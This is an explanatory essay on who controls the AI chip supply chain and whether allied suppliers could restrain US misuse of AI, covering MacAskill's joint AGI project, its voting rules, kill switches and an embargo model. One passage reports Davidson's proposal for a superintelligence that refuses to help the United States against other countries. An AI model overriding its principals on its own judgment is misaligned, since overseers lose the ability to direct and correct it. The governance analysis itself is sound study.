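# Allied control of the chip supply chain as a check on how the United States uses AI

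## Who makes AI chips, and how a supplier country could restrain the United States

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips called AI accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, yet no American company can produce an advanced accelerator without foreign suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the only machines that can print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside them. The Netherlands and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan buys most of its arms from the United States. In principle, these governments could withhold supplies from an American government that used AI dangerously. Whether that would work depends on how hard the suppliers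 are to replace and how Washington could retaliate.

### From design to data centre

The United States needs little from abroad to design AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the accelerators on sale, and Google and Amazon design their own. Their engineers arrange billions of transistors with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA has a German owner but grew out of an American firm.

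Nvidia owns no chip plants. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. It builds each chip in many layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new material and inspect the result. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), and only ASML sells EUV machines. The older deep ultraviolet method (DUV) is enough for coarser layers, and ASML and Japan's Nikon are the main suppliers of DUV machines. The machines for etching, deposition and inspection come largely from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo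 Electron in Japan. Taiwanese chip plants therefore contain a lot of American equipment, which American export law relies on.

Japan is strongest in materials. Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead the market for blank wafers, and Japanese chemical companies supply most of the photoresist.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can supply it with data fast enough. Three firms make essentially all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one accelerator, and TSMC dominates that step as well. The research institute Epoch AI counts logic, memory and packaging separately in its *AI chip components documentation*, because two accelerators can use very different amounts of each. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished accelerators in racks,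 and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft install the racks in data centres.

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated these stages are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

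| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home country | Share of market | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | 86% | – |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | 10,000 |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Netherlands, United States, Japan | 70% | – |
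| Silicon wafers | Five firms, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco | Mainly Japan | 90% | – |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC above all | Taiwan | 92% | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |

The 92 percent figure for fabrication comes from 2021 research, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* gives a similar, newer figure of about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Nvidia's 86 percent is a share of accelerators. Measured by computing power, its chips make up a little over 60 percent of the world's total, by Stanford HAI's count.

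The businesses where American companies are most visible are much less concentrated. Akimitsu puts the index at 1,410 for cloud computing and about 1,150 for the use of frontier AI models. The index is higher closer to the physical inputs, where the leading country is not always a U.S. ally. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require.

### How much of the world's AI computing power is American

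Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) has the most recent estimate of where finished chips go, based on customs and production records. It puts the American share of all AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier dataset of 500 large systems, put the American share at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

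Other estimates differ more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes an American share of 87 percent for 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, starts from that group's work but puts Europe's share at about 5 percent today and projects an American share of roughly 70 percent in 2031. Shares also depend on the unit of measurement. China has about 11.5 percent of the world total in gigawatts of power, but only about 5 percent in units of equivalent chip performance, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of it is located outside the United States.

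A supplier country can stop the growth of computing capacity by halting its exports, but it can't switch off these installed chips. According to Stanford HAI's figures, world capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that pace, chips less than a year old provide about 70 percent of total computing power at any moment. Demand also exceeds production. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the build-out, since new plants take years to build. American companies therefore could not easily replace a lost shipment.

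### What allies would want to prevent

The idea of an allied check is part of a wider argument about who should hold the most powerful AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to keep the lead together, in a loose network led by the United States. They argue that authoritarian governments suppress dissent and hide failures, which makes catastrophic accidents more likely. They also argue that a close race presses everyone to cut corners on safety, and that a clear democratic lead would ease that pressure.

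In this argument, the danger comes from outside the coalition. If the United States, its leading member, became the danger, concentration in a few allied states would be safe only to the extent that the other members could restrain it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that AI will concentrate power in ways that could undermine democratic accountability. They also say that the United States depends on its partners for capabilities that domestic investment could not quickly replace. It is unclear whether this dependence is strong enough to let those partners restrain the United States.

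A president, an agency or a small group could misuse AI to seize power at home and escape the control of courts, Congress and elections. The Carnegie paper describes how this could work in authoritarian states. Rulers have always needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and armies, which may become rival centres of power. Automated systems could reduce the need for workers who might organise, and AI makes surveillance cheaper. The same mechanism could work in countries that are not already authoritarian.

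The United States could also use AI to coerce its allies. A country that runs its hospitals, ministries or armed forces on American AI could lose access during a dispute. As early as 2021, Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, warned that digital dependence might push the EU into "a forced and unconditional alignment" with Washington.

The remaining danger is that the U.S. government or American companies develop AI recklessly, by skipping tests to stay ahead or building systems they cannot control. An accident of that kind would affect other countries too, so they have a direct stake in preventing it.

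### Chokepoints and leverage

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace them. Leverage is the ability to change another state's decisions by granting or withholding something it needs. Both ideas owe much to *Weaponised interdependence*, in which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) asked why global trade had given some states so much power over others.

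Farrell and Newman argue that networks of exchange tend to grow around a few hubs because companies save money by using the supplier or service that everyone else uses. A state with authority over a hub can use it for political ends, either by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by cutting others off (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its European allies used both methods through SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which some 11,000 financial institutions arrange payments, as long as they agreed with one another. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes this as a state exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

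Farrell and Newman argue that a state's position in a network gives it leverage only if it also has legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using it. Where a few countries share the hubs, their governments may have to act together. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML, which has no rival in EUV, so it could stop the sale of new machines by itself. South Korea could stop SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying American buyers, but Micron would continue to supply them. Farrell and Newman also argue that hubs are hard to replace in the short to medium term, but that networks can change in the long run.

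In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman expected only the United States and a few others, notably the EU and increasingly China, to benefit from the power to coerce others through economic networks. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their later cover story in Foreign Affairs, describes other countries beginning to treat the United States as it had long treated them.

Akimitsu distinguishes between an input's price and its availability. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price hardly changes what the chip costs. A cut-off does damage when a factory cannot get gallium at all.

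Accelerators are different because they are expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that computing equipment, mostly accelerators, makes up about 80 percent of the cost of building a data centre, so a 10 percent surcharge on that equipment would add about 8 percent to the total. But the largest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and they would probably pay the surcharge. A supplier country that wanted to change American policy, and not just raise revenue, would have to threaten to stop supplying accelerators.

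### Deterring an act and compelling a change

Deterring a state means discouraging it from doing something it has not yet done, while compelling it means making it do something, such as reverse a step it has already taken. *Navigating the great game of chokepoints* (Teer, de Ruijter and Rademaker, 2024), a study for the Dutch government, adds a third use of dependence, corrosion, which means wearing down the other side's capabilities whether or not it changes its mind.

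Deterrence can work without any threat. A Dutch party leader later admitted softening public criticism of China early in the COVID-19 pandemic because the Netherlands needed Chinese face masks. Deterrence also works between allies. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European energy companies left the country within months, even though the EU had made it illegal to leave because of the sanctions. They could not risk losing access to the dollar. Germany, France and Britain set up a separate payment channel for trade with Iran, which handled its first payment in March 2020 and closed in 2023.

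Attempts to compel a country to change its behaviour have a poorer record. In 2022 Russia cut gas deliveries to make European countries pay in roubles and to punish them for helping Ukraine. Some companies paid in roubles, but Western support for Ukraine grew, and Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 54 percent in January to 12 percent in October. The embargo on chip exports to Russia did not end the war either, though American and European leaders said it had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Teer and colleagues conclude that sanctions of this sort seldom change the behaviour of their main target, but do cause heavy damage.

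Europe could buy gas from other suppliers at a higher price, but only ASML sells EUV machines. China could not make up for lost chip supplies either, since its output of AI chips in 2025 was probably 1 to 4 percent of the American figure, according to a Carnegie estimate. Two of the conditions under which sanctions tend to succeed are the lack of a substitute supplier and a clear demand. An allied government would have more trouble with the second. It could clearly demand that the United States restore access to a particular model, but a demand to stop concentrating power would be vague. A leader in the middle of seizing power also has more to lose by giving in than by going without new chips.

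An allied check is therefore most plausible as a deterrent set up in advance. Reckless development may be an exception, because a chip shortage would directly slow American companies that were scaling up too fast, without allies having to persuade the US government.

### From indispensability to influence

A country that is hard to replace as a supplier still needs a way to turn that position into influence. *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes three. The first is consent. When another power needs European help, Europe can set terms. American limits on the sale of lithography machines to China, for instance, work only if the Dutch cooperate. The second is retaliation, since a country that can cut off a vital input can respond in kind when someone else cuts off theirs. The third is shared interest, because buyers who need European inputs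 gain a commercial reason to keep Europe stable, supplied and connected to the world economy.

These routes do not work against every kind of misuse. Consent helps only against plans that need foreign help, but a seizure of power inside the United States might need none beyond continued deliveries of chips. Retaliation is suited to cases where the United States coerces an ally, because the ally knows at once what has happened and what it wants back. Shared interest works without any government decision, but it also gives the supplier a reason for restraint, because ASML and TSMC depend on sales and a long embargo on American customers would damage them.

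EU law harmonises export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, but national governments issue the licences, so the pressure of a dispute over ASML would fall mainly on the Dutch government. Bruegel notes that even European countries with large chip industries have few officials who work only on semiconductors. Teer and colleagues add that one strong position may not be enough, because states weigh all their dependencies together. The Netherlands has ASML, but it relies on American cloud services, office software and military protection.

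### Washington's hold on foreign suppliers

Two rules in American export law give the United States some control over goods that foreigners make and sell abroad. The Commerce Department administers both and can change them without any ally's agreement.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under American export controls if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value, and the seller may then need an American licence to ship it. Parts and software count as controlled if they would themselves need a licence for that destination. The threshold is usually 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for a few embargoed countries and zero for some sensitive goods. Suppose a European company sells a machine for $100 million that contains $20 million worth of controlled American parts. The company can ship it without American permission if the threshold is 25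 percent, but not if it is 10 percent or zero.

Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can require a licence to sell a foreign-made chip to particular countries or buyers if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or machines, even if the chip contains no American parts. Practically every advanced plant uses American equipment, so the rule can cover nearly all advanced chips. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. Companies that violate the rule risk fines and the loss of American goods and technology.

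Neither rule obliges a foreign company to sell to the United States. If the Dutch government forbade ASML to deliver machines to American plants, ASML would break no American export rule by complying. But Washington could use the rules to retaliate by restricting ASML's sales to other countries, especially China, which accounted for 33 percent of the company's sales in 2025, according to Bruegel. The Dutch faced the same threat in earlier negotiations over those exports. Under its ordinary export controls, Washington could also block exports of the American components that go into ASML's machines. That would hurt the United States too, because without those components ASML could not build new machines for anyone, including TSMC and the other companies that make America's chips.

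## A proposal to share control of AGI with the chip-supplying countries

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a way for the chip-supplying countries to use their position to gain a share of control over the most advanced AI. His paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, was published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. It proposes that a group of democracies, including the United States, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together through an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI". By AGI, MacAskill means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply. If the US government preferred to develop AGI alone, the chip-supplying countries could threaten to withhold chips, EUV machines and other equipment.

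MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because a dictatorship in that country could then become a world dictatorship. He also wants the joint project to have a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He is less sure that a joint project would be better than well-regulated private companies, since it would centralise power and might be slow and bureaucratic. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to keep development in corporations and let people worldwide buy shares in them. This would give foreign shareholders a stake in AGI but no leverage over the American government.

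Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the plan as unfinished work that the organisation does not expect to continue. MacAskill had become more hesitant about the plan by the time he published it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will make it safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The nine founders, and why Taiwan is not one

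Five of the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because the chip supply chain gives them hard power over AI development. Germany contributes mainly through Zeiss and Trumpf, which make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's EUV machines. Materials such as those Japan supplies can matter as much as machines. Some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and a plant that lacks one may have to stop.

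By the same reasoning, Taiwan should be the first country on the list. MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chance that China, which claims the island, will eventually join. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and might get discounted shares in return for providing chip plants.

Leaving Taiwan out of the founding countries weakens the suppliers' threat to withhold supplies. MacAskill lists withholding accelerators among their options, but TSMC makes nearly all accelerators in Taiwan, which would have little reason to risk American protection for a project in which it had no founder's rights. The four chip-supplying founders could still withhold memory, materials and chipmaking machines, but a halt in machine deliveries would take longer to hurt American AI companies than a halt in chip deliveries.

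### The Intelsat precedent

In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The network covered every continent by 1969. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the members divided control in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Under the founding agreement, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed some European votes to pass them. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 percent.

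Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can accept limits on its own votes, but not that allies can impose them. The United States committed to a joint system before consulting its partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. MacAskill and Hadshar note that allies have more bargaining power over AGI because the United States cannot currently replace TSMC or ASML. They add that this could change if the United States built its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI.

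A promise to renegotiate might also help the partners less with AGI than with satellites. The Europeans accepted unfavourable satellite terms in 1964 in return for such a promise, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI made the United States much stronger, its partners would renegotiate from a weaker position.

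### Counting the votes

Members would invest in the project and vote in proportion to their equity. States that did not join but agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive some free equity. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no vote.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of votes if companies bought the whole 23% |
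|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | 19.5% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 13.0% |
| Other investors | 23% | 0% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which principles it should follow. Forethought suggests that allied influence over a few decisions would bring most of the benefits of a joint project, and that Washington might accept this influence if it could make the other decisions itself.

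A major decision would need the support of two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so any four could block it, including the four chip countries acting together. The Five Eyes countries, which are the other five founders, would always need the support of at least one chip country. Without this rule, the allies would be much weaker, because blocking a decision by votes alone takes more than a third of the total and the eight other founders have only 15 percent.

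The last column of the table shows each country's share if companies bought all the equity on sale and their shares were not counted. The United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. If other countries bought more than one point, its share would fall below two thirds again. But MacAskill wants to sell the 23 percent in stages, to pay for successive training runs. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with 67.5 percent, and only the founders' rule would bind it.

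The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal does not contain that rule. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so in the early years the United States could make all of them by itself, including amending the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, but American negotiators would have good reason not to correct it.

Even with the founders' rule, the allies could block new decisions but not force the United States to do anything. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, and all the other voters together have at most 48 percent of the vote. They could refuse to let a model be deployed, but they could not vote to withdraw it later. Members would also promise not to train very large models, above 10²⁷ calculations, outside the project without its approval. That approval is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could grant it to an American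 company without the allies' consent. The company would still have to accept checks that its model could not do much to automate AI research.

### If the United States took over the project

MacAskill thinks the United States might seize the project's data centres after creating AGI. Half of them would therefore be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, and six of these countries would have to agree to unlock them.

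One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would make the decryption key the constant term of a degree-five polynomial, a curve with six unknown coefficients, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the curve and the key, but five could learn nothing about the key. The Five Eyes countries would have only five points, so they could not unlock the model without a chip country.

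This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it. If the founders had unlocked a model for use in Virginia, soldiers who seized the data centre might be able to copy it from the machines. The allies would then depend on the kill switches, and MacAskill does not settle who could use them. If any founder could trigger them alone, an enemy could do so by hacking or blackmailing one of the nine governments. If the founders had to act unanimously, the United States could veto a shutdown of its own data centres. The switches would also have to work after American forces had cut the building's outside connections. Chips that stopped unless they kept receiving permission to run would be harder to use after a seizure than chips that waited for a stop command.

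MacAskill admits that the United States might reject kill switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, which would give each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy only that share. The United States would then keep its share and the private American data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

Other proposals would require fewer concessions from the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also favours a joint project, but would put its computers in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies could object or leave. The Manhattan Project shows the danger of this arrangement. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them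 the bomb after the war.

A partner can also leave once it no longer needs the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a country could join a treaty, build its own AI chip supply chain and then withdraw. The United States could do this without breaking any of MacAskill's rules, because none of them limits the construction of American chip plants.

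The allies could also try to build the restraint into the AI. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the model's principles should keep it from being loyal to any single country or person. Tom Davidson, writing in Forethought's newsletter in 2026, wants superintelligence that refuses to help the United States crush other countries. But he points out that allies would have to not only inspect the training but also be sure that Americans could not retrain, replace or overpower the system later. He compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war.

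### Whether a coalition is safer than one country

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. First, each government fears being dominated by the others, so all will demand checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that at least five of them did would be about 0.09 percent.

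That calculation makes the plan look better than it is. The median leader decides only if votes are roughly equal, and under this plan the American president would control most decisions. The leaders' ambitions are also not independent, since authoritarian movements copy one another and cheap AI surveillance would tempt all the leaders at the same time. In a survey cited in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), 31 percent of people in the countries most likely to join such a project approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 64 percent across all 24 countries surveyed.

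The argument about mutual fear is better, especially for misuse that depends on secrecy. As Belfield argues, a joint project would have to tell its members when it would train a model, for how long, on how many chips and with what data. A small group in Washington would find it harder to train a secret model in a joint project than in a national one.

But by joining, the suppliers would give up their freedom to withhold supplies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that countries outside a leading AGI project could check it by threatening to withhold chipmaking components, and that this becomes less likely if the suppliers are inside the project. MacAskill offers Washington a guaranteed supply of chips as one benefit. In return, the allies would get a veto over a few decisions, which is a good exchange only if the veto still holds in a crisis.

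### Would Washington believe the threats?

MacAskill agrees that the threats look very unlikely today. He expects this to change near AGI, when governments may believe that another country's superintelligence could soon leave them powerless. Such a government might accept economic losses it would never accept in a trade dispute. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

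Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that countries might use the chip chokepoints if the next few years went badly enough, though he writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that doing so would be "economically suicidal". He also sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

The United States would also become more determined as AGI approached. MacAskill himself says that American leaders who expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would accept much greater sacrifices to reach one. They could also threaten their allies' security. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, and doubts that they could provide that protection themselves or get it from Britain or France.

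The allies have the most leverage while American companies still need many more chips to reach AGI. But the allies' threats become believable only when AGI seems close, and by then the United States may have enough chips. Davidson also expects the middle powers' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and urges them to press their demands early. MacAskill thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would persuade them more than threats would.

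Allies could enforce a smaller demand more easily. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, imagines allies building their own frontier AI with Nvidia's chips, and restricting EUV machines and materials if the US government blocked the chips. The government could satisfy them by letting the sales continue, and Nvidia would lobby for that. In MacAskill's proposal, the allies would want a veto over what the most powerful American AI may do, which the government would be much less willing to give.

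### Detecting misuse and agreeing to act

A country would notice at once if it lost access to an American model, but it might not notice an American agency using the same model to track political opponents. Large computing clusters are fairly easy to monitor, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, although more efficient algorithms could make dangerous development easier to hide. Monitoring what the chips are doing is harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for tools that can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), and describes the existing ones as prototypes that must become robust against attacks by states. Even a perfect tool would not reveal misuse, because tracking dissidents and managing hospital records are both inference.

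Allied staff inside a joint project could discover a secret training run or a change to the model's principles, but they would know much less about how the police or the army used a model after the founders approved its deployment.

The allies would also have to interpret the evidence the same way. An American president who ignored a court ruling or postponed an election might have a legal argument, and each allied government would have reasons to accept it. Washington could strengthen those reasons. Leicht expects it to offer individual countries data-centre investment or exemptions from export controls, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join even a coalition to build AI of their own. If the four chip countries were blocking a decision by themselves, one defection would end the block.

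Allies could prevent some of these problems. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc to increase their bargaining power, and MacAskill wants a group of democracies to organise before talks with Washington begin. Leicht suggests that members commit money and infrastructure that they cannot take back if they defect. They could also agree in advance on acts that would trigger a halt in supplies, such as expelling allied inspectors, so they would have less to argue about in a crisis. Such triggers would work best for open violations and do little against undetected misuse.

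### Threatening to supply China

MacAskill also mentions a threat to supply China instead of the United States. This threat is central to Davidson's plan. He argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should demand access to American frontier AI in return for their chips and equipment. He thinks they should be willing to supply China if Washington refuses, and that the threat will work only if this willingness is real.

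Supplying China with EUV machines would be far more dangerous than halting deliveries to the United States. The allies could resume deliveries, but they could not take back machines that Chinese engineers had learned to use. China would also catch up faster, which would make the race more dangerous. The allies would lose leverage too, since a China that could make advanced chips would need them less and could sell chips to others. *The Closing Window* recommends nearly the opposite policy, which is to keep chipmaking concentrated and sell the equipment only to places likely to accept future inspections.

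Japan and South Korea would be especially unconvincing because they would be arming the country they want the United States to protect them from. The United States could also use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to punish their companies for such sales.

A simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026) provides weak evidence that suppliers would not switch sides. Language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over the American chip export controls of 2022. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese participants, and the suppliers joined the Western side. The models based their behaviour on the participants' records in an ordinary trade dispute, so the result is a poor guide to how governments would act if they feared losing their independence to an American superintelligence.

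If MacAskill's plan succeeded, the suppliers would stop threatening to sell to China. They would promise not to sell to countries that broke the limits on training, and China could either join or observe the limits in return for cheap AI access and a share of the profits. The risk comes during the negotiations, when a supplier might have to start preparing sales to China before Washington would take the threat seriously.

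## What would happen if allies stopped supplying chips or chipmaking machines

How quickly an embargo hurt the United States would depend on what the allies withheld. American companies would run short of new accelerators within weeks if Taiwan stopped shipping them, but might not notice for years if the Netherlands stopped delivering EUV machines. In both cases, the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

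### How soon each measure would take effect

The delays below are rough estimates, based on where each product enters the supply chain.

| What allies withhold | Who would have to act | Likely delay before American companies get fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators or advanced packaging | Taiwan | Weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to a few months |
| Spare parts and servicing for American plants | Netherlands | Weeks to months, and only for chips made in those plants |
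| New EUV machines for American plants | Netherlands | A year or more |

Taiwan could have the fastest effect by halting chip shipments. Demand for accelerators exceeds production, so companies install them as they arrive and keep few in reserve. Taiwan could also reverse the halt easily, because TSMC could keep making chips during the dispute and ship them when it ended.

Most South Korean memory goes to Taiwan for packaging rather than directly to the United States. To withhold it from the United States, the South Korean government would have to either make TSMC promise not to put it into accelerators for American buyers or cut off TSMC completely, which would hurt buyers everywhere. Packaging plants could also keep working for a while with the memory they had in stock.

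Either Taiwan or South Korea could act alone. An accelerator needs both a processor and memory to work, so a country that controls most of one stage of production can stop most deliveries. The Netherlands has less leverage in the short term because the EUV machines it has already exported would continue to print chips.

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 will exist by 2031. If ASML delivered none for a year, there would be about a tenth fewer in 2031 than forecast.

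A halt that covered only American plants would do much less. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand for ASML's machines will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers already want to order for 2030. ASML could therefore sell the machines to TSMC, which could use them in Taiwan to make chips for the same American customers. The halt would mainly keep chip production out of the United States, which would not by itself restrain Washington but would preserve Taiwan's ability to do so later.

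### Servicing and remote shutdown

ASML sends engineers to work beside its machines in customers' plants. Dylan says customers find it hard to do this work themselves. In the EUV light source, which has more than 450,000 components, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. Engineers can learn to replace the wiring around the source's nozzle only from experience.

ASML also earns a lot of money from this dependence. It earned about €3.3 billion from its installed machines in the September quarter of 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML vs. Lam Research*, an article for investors.

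It is unclear how long a machine would run without ASML's help. Evertiq's *ASML*, a trade-press article, predicts that EUV machines would stop working without the company's technicians, but does not estimate how soon. ASML made a similar argument in June 2026, after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company denied this, saying its machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so nobody could easily move or run one without its knowledge. ASML had an obvious interest in saying this, but its account fits what Dylan says about the engineers.

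ASML also says it can account for every installed machine through telemetry, data that the machines send back automatically (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

The evidence that ASML can switch off machines remotely is weaker. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. TSMC gave the same assurance, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), which summarises the Bloomberg report. The technology news site TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown could reportedly work through software updates ASML installs during maintenance. ASML declined to comment to TNW.

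If the shutdown depends on updates, an American plant could refuse them or disconnect its machines from the network. The plant would then lose normal maintenance, but ASML could cause much the same loss by recalling its engineers, so the remote switch might add little. The assurances also concerned machines captured by an enemy, and ASML might be much less willing to disable machines owned by paying customers in an allied country.

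Washington could soften the effect of a servicing halt. Engineers at American plants are subject to American law, and the government or the plants' owners could offer them new jobs. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light sources, so some of the most complicated spare parts are already in the United States. Zeiss's mirrors would be harder to replace. Plants could take parts from some machines to keep others running, but their output would gradually fall.

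### A simple model of a one-year embargo

Suppose that American companies have one unit of installed compute, meaning AI chips already running in data centres, and that this stock normally grows by a factor *g* each year. They would normally add *g* − 1 units in a year. If domestic suppliers can provide a share *d* of those additions, the stock after a year's embargo is

1 + *d*(*g* − 1).

If compute normally triples in a year, *g* is 3. With a domestic share of 10 percent, the United States would end the year with 1.2 times its starting stock instead of 3 times. With a domestic share of 50 percent, it would have twice its starting stock. An embargo therefore slows growth but does not reduce the stock below its starting level.

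The weakest domestic stage sets *d*, because every accelerator has to pass through all the stages. Suppose American plants could fabricate 30 percent of the processors that American companies need, make 10 percent of the memory and package 5 percent of the accelerators. They could then finish only 5 percent of the accelerators those companies need. Doubling packaging to 10 percent would double that output, but doubling fabrication to 60 percent would not increase it. Even a widely publicized new American chip factory therefore might not make an embargo less effective.

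The best current estimate of *g* is somewhat below 3. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Li finds that worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year. Stanford HAI's average of 3.3 is higher, but it includes the surge after the release of ChatGPT. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You measures the chips sold each quarter instead of the total stock, and finds that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2023 at roughly sixfold. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so Josh You's estimate agrees well with Li's.

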